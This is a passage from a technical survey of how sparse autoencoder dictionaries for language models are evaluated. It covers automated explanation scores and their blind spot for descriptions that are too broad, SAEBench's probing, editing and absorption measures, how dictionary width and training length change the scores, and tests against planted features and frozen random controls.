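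Sparsity may explain some of the disagreement. A strict limit on active latents makes an SAE more likely to merge "blue" and "square", and the main experiments in *A Testable Theory* relaxed that limit from 32 active latents to 128 as the SAEs widened. The 70% figure still held with the limit fixed at 128, so changing the limit didn't cause the persistence. But the evidence of divergence comes from language models' activations for individual tokens, which may be organised differently from an embedding model's single vector for a whole text.

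The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the share of matching latents can fall while their number grows. Paulo and Belrose found matches for 42% of 32,768 latents, or about 14,000, and for 30% of 131,072, or about 39,000, although these figures come from different models. *A Testable Theory* also found that more common latents were more likely to persist. The evidence that dictionaries converge is therefore strongest for common concepts, which even a small dictionary tends to cover.

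## Scores for how well a dictionary's entries can be explained

Explanation scores measure how well a short description of a latent predicts when it activates. They come closer to measuring understanding than reconstruction error does, but they depend on which model writes the descriptions, which model checks them, and which passages the models read.

### How automated scoring works

SAEs have far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so language models do most of the work. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their procedure has five steps:

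1. Run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text, and record where each latent activates.
2. For each latent, show a language model (the explainer) 40 passages of 32 tokens where the latent activates, with the active words marked and their activation strengths listed.
3. Have the explainer write a description. For one latent, which activated on "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", it described words for movement or change, often a return.
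4. Give the description and some other passages to a second language model (the scorer), and have it predict where the latent activates.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

In the original 2023 method, called simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the neuron or latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that use less compute and require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer decides whether the latent activates anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it receives a passage with some words marked and decides whether the latent activates on those words.

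The table gives their estimates of what it costs to score 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, at 2024 prices.

| Method | Scored by Llama 70B | Scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release. At these prices, running detection on all 16 million latents of OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 would cost about $94,000 with Llama, while token-by-token simulation with Claude would cost about $35 million. Writing the descriptions costs much less, about $200 per million latents.

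Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, and their scores match human ratings about as well. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection is more lenient in one way, because the scorer can recognise the right kind of passage without knowing which word matters.

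All three tests can also give a low score to a latent that is better explained by its effect on the model's output than by the text that activates it. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages where it activates have no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues described latents by their effects on the output, those with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better than those with high ones.

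### When the description is too broad

A description of a latent may miss some of its activations, which lowers recall, or predict activations that don't occur, which lowers precision. The usual tests detect missed activations much more reliably than wrongly predicted ones.

Leo Gao noticed the problem during the 2023 project, when he found a neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues later explained that a description covering every "stop" still gets a high score.

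For example, suppose "stop" appears 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, 50 of those follow "don't" or "can't", and a latent activates on only those 50. The description "stop" predicts all of them, so its recall is 100%. But it also predicts 950 activations that never happen, so its precision is 5%.

A detection test might use 100 passages where the latent activates and 100 random ones where it doesn't. The scorer would get all the active passages right, and nearly all the others because only about 0.3% of random 32-token passages contain "stop". Its accuracy would be 99.8%. If every inactive passage contained "stop" without "don't" or "can't", its accuracy would be 50%.

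Simulation has the same weakness. If we treat a rare latent as simply on or off, the correlation over ordinary text is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}} = \sqrt{0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.22.$$

But to save money, researchers usually test on a small sample of the most strongly activating passages and random ones. If "stop" never appears in that sample without "don't" or "can't", the correlation is 1.

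The gap between score and precision grows as latents become narrower, as they tend to in wider SAEs. In the next table, the description stays "stop" and only the latent changes.

| The latent activates on | Activations in 10 million tokens | Precision of "stop" | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 50 | 5% | 99.8% |
| "Stop" after "can't" in song lyrics | 5 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

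Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents scored higher. The latents in these larger SAEs may have been easier to explain, but the scores could also be higher because the descriptions were too broad and the random passages didn't reveal this.

Direct checks of precision have found errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had supposedly explained best. The descriptions had a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the activations they predicted didn't occur. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI reversed the test by giving a language model a latent's description and having it write ten sentences that should activate the latent. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the sentences didn't activate the latent. The group also proposed taking counterexamples from passages that activate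 similar latents, which would include many more near misses like "stop" on its own.

Gao and colleagues explained latents using patterns of tokens with wildcards, which take less compute to check against a lot of text than English descriptions do. One latent's pattern had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, while another's had a precision of 6% and a recall of 5%. On GPT-2 small, these patterns generally worked best for SAEs with more latents in total and fewer active at once. This is better evidence that width helps, because it takes precision into account. However, the patterns can capture only latents that respond to particular strings of words, so they would miss one that responds to sarcasm, for example.

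### Averages per latent and the total explained

Papers usually report the average score over a sample of latents, with each latent counting equally. That average can rise even if people can't explain any more of the model's activity.

Suppose an SAE has 100 latents. Ten broad ones supply half of all activation and score 0.5, while 90 narrow ones supply the other half and score 0.9. The plain average is 0.86, but weighting each latent by its share of activation gives 0.70. If a wider SAE splits every narrow latent into ten, each still scoring 0.9, the plain average rises to 0.90. The weighted average stays at 0.70 because the broad latents are as hard to explain as before. Neither average counts the activity the SAE fails to reconstruct, since no latent represents it.

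Gao and colleagues tried to measure the total directly. They predicted each latent's activations from its token pattern, passed the predictions through the decoder, and inserted the result into GPT-2 small in place of the original activations. The added loss reflects errors from both the SAE and the descriptions, and errors on common latents count for more. Larger and sparser SAEs did better on this test too. This is probably the best evidence for width from explanation scores, although it covers only one small model and simple patterns.

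In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked whether the latents that supply the most activation are harder to explain. They sampled over 28,000 latents from more than 600 SAEs and sorted them by dominance, a latent's average share of all activation on a token. The scorer read a description of the latent and three passages, one each from its low, medium and high activation ranges, and had to order the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

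The scorer ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was largest for BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 percentage points, while JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that activate equally often, and when they used other explainers and scorers. Equal weighting therefore makes SAEs look somewhat more explainable than they are, though by much less than in the invented example.

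Dominant latents were also more redundant. In the typical SAE, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) as the average active latent. Near-duplicates can have quite different descriptions. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent activates around "the" and another around possessives such as "their". They rarely activate together, but their decoder directions are similar, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely by a similar amount. Accurate descriptions of when each one activates would suggest two separate mechanisms, even though both have much the same effect on the model. Zhang and Wang compared latents within each dictionary, so we can't tell from these results whether mixing and redundancy get worse as dictionaries get wider.

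### How much the scoring setup matters

If a wider SAE in one paper has a higher average score than a narrower SAE in another, the difference might come from the scoring procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on choices like these. They scored about 250 latents per experiment for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying the source of the text, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer, the wording of the description and the type of SAE.

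The table shows how consistent each latent's score was between runs on Pythia-160M, measured as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means the scores fully agree between runs, while 0 or below means a latent's score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
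| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Drawing new passages from the same source completely reshuffled the simulation scores. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in these scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Across all tests, the type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% of the variation and the source of the text for 50%. Some of the text's effect is legitimate, because a latent for computer code may not activate on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two general collections of web text.

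Averages were much steadier than individual scores, as we would expect if most of the noise cancels out. Across four text sources, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while its average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 250 latents has a standard error of 0.013. A comparison of widths can therefore be informative if researchers use the same text, explainer and scorer throughout. A gain of 0.05 between papers with different setups means little. The ten best-explained latents in one run may also be almost entirely different from the ten in the next.

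The study used a single scorer and one layer per model, and it didn't isolate the effect of width. Its results limit which comparisons we can trust, but they don't rule out that wider SAEs are easier to explain.

### Comparison with concepts that people labelled

Another way to avoid the quirks of language-model scorers is to use data that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their images were bird photographs labelled with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

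For each label, they looked for up to three latents that together activate on the right images. They measured the match with an F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. A larger dictionary gets more good matches by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. They then tested the matched latents on pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, such as a plain belly edited to be striped. The right latents should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears.

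More latents helped only up to a point, which varied between types of SAE. For CLIP on the bird photographs, the match with human labels was best at 256 latents for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. With TopK, the response to edited images peaked early and then got much worse, even as the match with labels kept improving. On everyday scenes, the response to edits generally peaked between 512 and 1,024 latents, although Matryoshka SAEs did best at 2,048. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes offer the best trade-off.

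These sizes don't carry over to language models, where even a small SAE usually has more than 4,096 latents. The decline might also reflect finer concepts rather than worse ones. If "striped belly" splits evenly into ten accurate latents that never overlap, the best three cover 30% of the striped bellies, and the F1 score is 0.46. Someone studying types of stripe might prefer the larger dictionary, but the splitting makes it harder for an auditor to check whether a particular concept is present, because they have to find all ten latents.

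### Compute spent on the explainer

A better explainer can also raise the score of an unchanged dictionary. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the 2023 work that average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neurons responded.

Later results suggest that using a larger model to write descriptions doesn't always improve them much. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers generally scored higher, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better than Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as a person. Having Llama reason step by step took more compute without significantly improving its descriptions. Claude also gave the same descriptions higher simulation scores than Llama did on average, so scores depend on the scorer too.

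More recent systems use the extra compute to run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes several competing descriptions of a latent or neuron, writes prompts to test them, and revises them based on the results. It produced better descriptions than an explainer that makes a single attempt. An agent that proposed "stop" as a description could test the word with and without "don't" and catch the error that testing on random passages misses.

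Explainer compute is separate from the compute that trains the dictionary, so researchers have to vary each on its own to tell their effects apart. Suppose an old explainer scores 0.70 on a narrow SAE and 0.73 on a wide one, and a new explainer scores 0.82 and 0.85. A team that upgrades the SAE and the explainer together would see a gain of 0.15, but only 0.03 of it comes from width. Both also draw on the same budget, so a wider dictionary leaves less compute for describing each latent.

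### Goodfire's case for neurons

If better explainers account for much of the progress, they should also work on a model's own neurons, which require no dictionary training. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that they do. One of them, Nick Cammarata, started the 2023 project when he was at OpenAI. By that project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

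The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Agents wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested with methods including detection and simulation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons inside a model's layers are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

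Some neurons also look less mixed when researchers examine what they contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron activates, omits the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

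The rise from 1.7% to 90% can't all be due to better explainers, because the language model and the standard for success also changed. Cammarata credits both modern models and better tools, and cautions that the 90% is rough and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. In controlled comparisons from 2024, Paulo and colleagues used the same procedure to explain SAE latents and neurons. The latents scored significantly higher, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token. That gap may have narrowed with newer explainers. To find out, researchers would need to have the same 2026 agents describe neurons and SAEs of several widths in one model.

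The neuron results also may not extend to other models. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Keeping just the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the network selected for each token raised that model's loss by only 2.9%. The post applies the same limit on added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear description, someone explaining a larger model's prediction may have many more descriptions to read.

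Another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that the results depend on the text Goodfire used. It suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and checking whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The same objection applies to SAE latents scored on ordinary web text, because a description can be accurate there and still fail on the unusual inputs that a safety auditor cares about most.

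## SAEBench and how its scores change with width and training

An explanation score covers one latent at a time. Someone who wants to find or remove a particular concept in a model also needs to know whether a few latents capture all of that concept and little else. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues test this with concepts that people have already labelled, and they also include more familiar measures.

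SAEBench trained over 200 SAEs with seven architectures, widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. The SAEs cover one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in their scores don't come from the data. An appendix adds results for Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents.

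SAEBench has eight measures, and its developers advise against combining them into a single score because people use SAEs for different purposes. Two of the eight are loss recovered and an explanation score based on detection. The explanation score uses 14 passages for each latent, ten of them random. A judge that always answered "doesn't activate" would be right about 71% of the time, so a rise from 80% to 85% is a rise from about 9 to 14 points above that baseline.

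### Finding a concept with a few latents

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. For French text, it works like this:

1. Average each latent's activation over passages in French, and again over passages in other languages.
2. Pick the *k* latents with the largest difference between the two averages.
3. Train a simple classifier on those *k* numbers and measure its accuracy on new passages.

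Karvonen and colleagues use 35 such yes-or-no tasks, on subjects like languages, professions and news topics, and concentrate on *k* = 1. If a dictionary has a single latent for French, accuracy will be close to 100%. If it has separate latents for French news and French recipes, the best single latent will miss much of the French text, and five latents will do better than one. For comparison, a classifier that uses a single coordinate of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream gets about 65%.

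The absorption test uses spelling. A classifier trained on the model's own activations provides a direction for "starts with S". A word's absorption score is the share of the SAE's representation of that direction supplied by latents other than the main "starts with S" ones. If the main latent supplies 1 unit on the word "short" and a latent for "short" supplies 3, the score is 75%.

### Changing one concept and leaving others alone

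The remaining four tests involve editing latents. RAVEL, for example, tests whether such edits can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The evaluation encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and learns from labelled examples which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the edited latents, and the model completes sentences about the country and language of Paris. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. If the country changes in 70% of cases and the language stays the same in 80%, the score is 0.75. Karvonen and colleagues trained a method specifically for this task as an upper reference point, and it scored 0.87.

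Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. Suppose someone trains it to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training texts is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier will rely partly on gender. A second classifier, trained to predict gender, identifies the latents that contribute most to that prediction. The evaluation sets the top 20 or so to zero and tests the first classifier on texts in which both professions include men and women. The score is

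$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{removed} - A_{biased}}{A_{clean} - A_{biased}},$$

where $A_{biased}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{removed}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{clean}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If these are 65%, 77% and 95%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, without needing a biased dataset. One version has a classifier for each of five professions, including dentists and architects. The evaluation removes the latents that matter most to the dentist classifier, then compares that classifier's drop in accuracy with the average drop for the other four. If the dentist classifier loses 15 percentage points and the others lose an average of 3, the result for dentists is 0.12. The TPP score is the average over all the professions. It can be low because the removed latents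 hold only part of the concept, or because the other classifiers also rely on them.

The last test, unlearning, measures how well forcing biology-related latents to negative values makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology. The score counts only edits that preserve at least 99% of the model's correct answers on unrelated subjects.

RAVEL and unlearning measure changes in the model's answers, and adjusting a few latents may be enough to change an answer even if the concept is spread over many. SCR and TPP test more strictly whether the chosen latents capture the whole concept, because setting those latents to zero removes the concept fully only if they do. But they measure effects on small classifiers rather than on the language model's behaviour.

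### Scores as dictionaries widen

As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and explanations generally rose for every architecture. Absorption got worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores with 20 latents removed fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which use the JumpReLU architecture, showed much the same pattern up to a million latents, and their TPP scores fell too.

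Outside SAEBench, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also reports that absorption of first-letter concepts increased as ReLU and TopK SAEs became wider and sparser.

The effect of width on sparse probing scores depends more on the layer. In an earlier release of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries scored worse in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, while results in later layers were mixed.

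In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each evaluation five times on two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.871 | 0.852 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| SCR, 5 latents removed | 0.215 | 0.114 |
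| SCR, 20 removed | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| SCR, 50 removed | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| SCR, 100 removed | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| SCR, 500 removed | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| TPP, 20 removed | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| TPP, 500 removed | 0.400 | 0.345 |

Most of the changes are small. Probing accuracy fell by two or three points on SAEBench's original tasks, but on a larger set of 113 tasks, single-latent accuracy was 0.763 for both SAEs. SCR fell much more, by 28% with 20 latents removed and 47% with five. Width may not be the only cause of these differences, because the wider SAE was trained on more tokens and the two may also differ in sparsity.

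### Feature splitting and the number of latents removed

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that SCR falls because of feature splitting. If a narrow SAE represents gender with 20 latents and a wide one spreads the same information across 80, removing 20 latents erases all of the gender information from the narrow SAE but only a quarter of it from the wide one.

The decline could also be an artefact of the test, since removing 20 latents takes out a smaller share of a wider dictionary. To check, SAEBench removed between 5 and 500 latents from SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. It reports that the wider SAEs still did worse for architectures without Matryoshka's nested structure. One exception is the ReLU design, which improved with width but started with the lowest scores.

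Chanin's figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. When about the same share of latents is removed from each SAE (5 of 16,000 and 20 of 65,000), the wider one scores slightly higher, at 0.263 against 0.215. But its best score with any number of removals is 0.364, compared with 0.410 for the narrower one. Removing more latents therefore makes up much of the difference, but not all of it, and anyone who checks the latents by hand has more descriptions to read.

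Absorption could explain the rest. If a latent for nurses has absorbed part of the direction for women, setting it to zero removes evidence about both profession and gender, while keeping it preserves some of the bias.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by forcing part of the dictionary to stay general. In the versions Chanin trained with fixed nested sizes, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so do the first 8,192 and the full 32,768. The first group has too few latents to give every word beginning with L its own, so a general latent for the letter has to activate on "lion". A more specific latent outside that group can't easily replace the general one, because the first group still has to reconstruct the activations without the specific latent.

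The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage doesn't seem to come from better training data or settings. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they used the same data order and hyperparameters as SAEBench's other designs. They beat the alternatives by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. The SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly.

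Google DeepMind has since used a version of the Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, partly to reduce absorption, one of the known drawbacks of width. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* still recommends fairly wide SAEs, with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60, to most people who want to find features connected with a model's behaviour.

SAEBench probably understates how much width helps an SAE represent rare concepts. Its labelled tests cover common concepts such as French, dentists and the letter S, which even a small dictionary is likely to represent. A larger dictionary could gain thousands of latents for rare concepts without scoring better on these tests, and it would score worse if it split the common concepts across several latents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled tests examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents.

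### The effect of sparsity

No L0 is best on every measure. A low L0 often gives better explanation scores, while a high one gives better reconstruction and less absorption. SCR tends to peak at an L0 between 20 and 200. Scores on TPP and RAVEL, which also test whether an SAE separates concepts, are higher above 400, where each token activates far more latents than researchers usually allow. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on active latents forces the SAE to merge several concepts into one latent. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

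Researchers therefore have to compare widths at similar L0 values. If a wider SAE is also denser, it could score higher on RAVEL and lower on explanations because of its density rather than its width. The SAEBench comparison reduces this problem by averaging over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, but L0 values within that range still differ between architectures.

### Scores as training lengthens

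Karvonen and colleagues also scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points during training, from the untrained network to 500 million tokens. Many measures reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, then improved slowly over the remaining 90% of the training compute.

They caution that a small gain in score may reflect a large improvement in quality, and that longer training may be worthwhile, especially for wide dictionaries. Later results from Ghosh and colleagues give this some support. One of their ReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 16,000 latents and an unusually high L0 of about 1,300. When training increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens, its explanation score rose only from 0.703 to 0.712 and its single-latent probing accuracy from 0.756 to 0.805, while its RAVEL score fell from 0.657 to 0.641.

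The latents can change much more than these scores do. In another comparison, Ghosh and colleagues matched each latent in a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens with its closest counterpart in one trained on 500 million. One latent in the first SAE responded to words about cancer, diseases and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematics, code and formatting symbols. A researcher studying that latent would reach different conclusions from the two SAEs, though the change isn't necessarily an improvement.

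Chanin tracked four SAEs with 32,768 latents over a longer training run, up to 1.5 billion tokens. Their explanation, sparse probing and RAVEL scores kept improving. TPP improved when the evaluation removed ten or fewer latents but declined when it removed 50 or more. SCR with 20 latents removed fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens in both BatchTopK SAEs, which is one of Chanin's reasons for considering SCR and TPP unreliable.

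### What the results can say about compute

SAEBench trained SAEs of every width on the same number of tokens. An SAE with 65,000 latents took 16 times as much compute to train as one with 4,000, but it had to learn 16 times as many latents from the same amount of data. The wider SAEs may therefore have been undertrained compared with the narrower ones.

We can roughly estimate the shortfall in tokens from Gao and colleagues' trend for GPT-4, by which 16 times the latents would need about six times the tokens. If 500 million tokens were just enough for 4,000 latents, 65,000 latents would need about 3 billion, and total compute would rise nearly 100-fold instead of 16-fold.

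Koriagin and colleagues trained their Llama-3.1 8B SAEs with three different token budgets, which gives a direct example of how much the amount of training can matter.

| Training tokens | Explained variance, 16,000 latents | Explained variance, 128,000 latents | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 63.9% | 67.3% | 3.4 points |
| 640 million | 65.2% | 71.1% | 5.9 points |
| 1.28 billion | 65.3% | 72.0% | 6.7 points |

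The narrow SAE had almost stopped improving by 640 million tokens, while the wide one was still gaining. Training both on 128 million tokens would show only half the benefit of width seen at 1.28 billion. SAEBench trains on 500 million tokens, so its results probably also understate the benefit of width for reconstruction. The effect may be smaller there because its widest SAEs have half as many latents as the wide one here.

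Undertraining is a less convincing explanation for the measures that got worse. Karvonen and colleagues noted in their earlier release that absorption increases with training time, so longer training could make the wider SAEs look worse. Poor training can even make the absorption score look better. The ReLU SAEs in that release had little absorption, but those the researchers later trained with an improved method had the most of any architecture. They traced the earlier result to a large number of dead latents. Chanin's BatchTopK SAEs scored lower on SCR with more training, so training on more tokens wouldn't obviously have reversed the decline with width.

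The Gemma Scope results support the same conclusion, because those SAEs trained for much longer and the wider ones received more data. Zaher and colleagues report that SAEs with 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. Using the GPT-4 trend, they estimate that the widest SAEs needed about 60 billion tokens to be as fully trained as the narrowest, roughly four times what they received. By the same calculation, SAEs with 65,000 latents needed about 10 billion tokens, not far above the 8 billion they received. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the SCR gap between the two SAEs in Chanin's comparison.

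None of these experiments measures how SCR or absorption changes with compute when each compute budget uses its best combination of width and tokens. But the results suggest that the best combination depends on the purpose. In the Llama experiments, training 128,000 latents on 128 million tokens took about 20% less SAE compute than training 16,000 latents on 1.28 billion tokens, and explained two percentage points more of the variance. Width is therefore the better use of compute for accurate reconstruction, but the narrower dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE may be better for isolating a common concept in a few latents.

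## Tests of the measures with random controls and known answers

Researchers can test a proxy for understanding by applying it to an SAE that should score poorly, such as one with random weights, and checking whether it does. They can also build artificial activations out of known features, train SAEs on them, and check whether the SAEs with the best scores recovered the most features.

### SAEs trained on planted features

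Korznikov and colleagues tested whether accurate reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features, using artificial activations whose features they knew. They picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

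In the simplest version, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, which shows that the task was solvable.

In the second version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

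The features the SAEs recovered were almost all common ones. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many features form hierarchies, in which a narrow feature like "dog" can appear only when a broader one like "animal" does. Some features also tend to occur together. The directions overlap less than in the smaller test. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, compared with roughly 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B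 would overlap about as much as those in *SynthSAEBench*.

The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. The SAEs with the best reconstruction did not have the best latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever the previous ones missed, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but generally matched the features best. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well.

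Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. They used other training settings and another measure of recovery, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable. At an L0 of 20, their SAEs that explained more variance also recovered the features better. For example, TopK explained 90% of the variance and had an average similarity to the true features of 0.64, while Matryoshka explained 77% and had an average similarity of 0.31. Ranking SAEs by explained variance can therefore be right in some comparisons and wrong in others, and a high value doesn't show that an SAE has found most of the features.

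### SAEs with parts frozen at random values

Real language models come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to controls. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part restricted to random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction, but the encoder can still learn when to activate it.
- **Frozen encoder:** random directions determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
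- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

They argued that fully trained SAEs should easily beat the controls if the usual scores measured learned features. But the reported scores were close. The controls scored 0.87 on explanation against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, the editing test.

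These figures mix different controls, however. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing score from the frozen one. The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction *w* with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start *r* has the form

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where *u* can be any direction at right angles to *r*. Training can point *u* almost exactly at a real feature, which gives the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

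Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starts. That rules out a close match, but a latent can carry a lot of information about a feature without matching it closely. Their results with tighter limits show how much a little freedom helps. The table is for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

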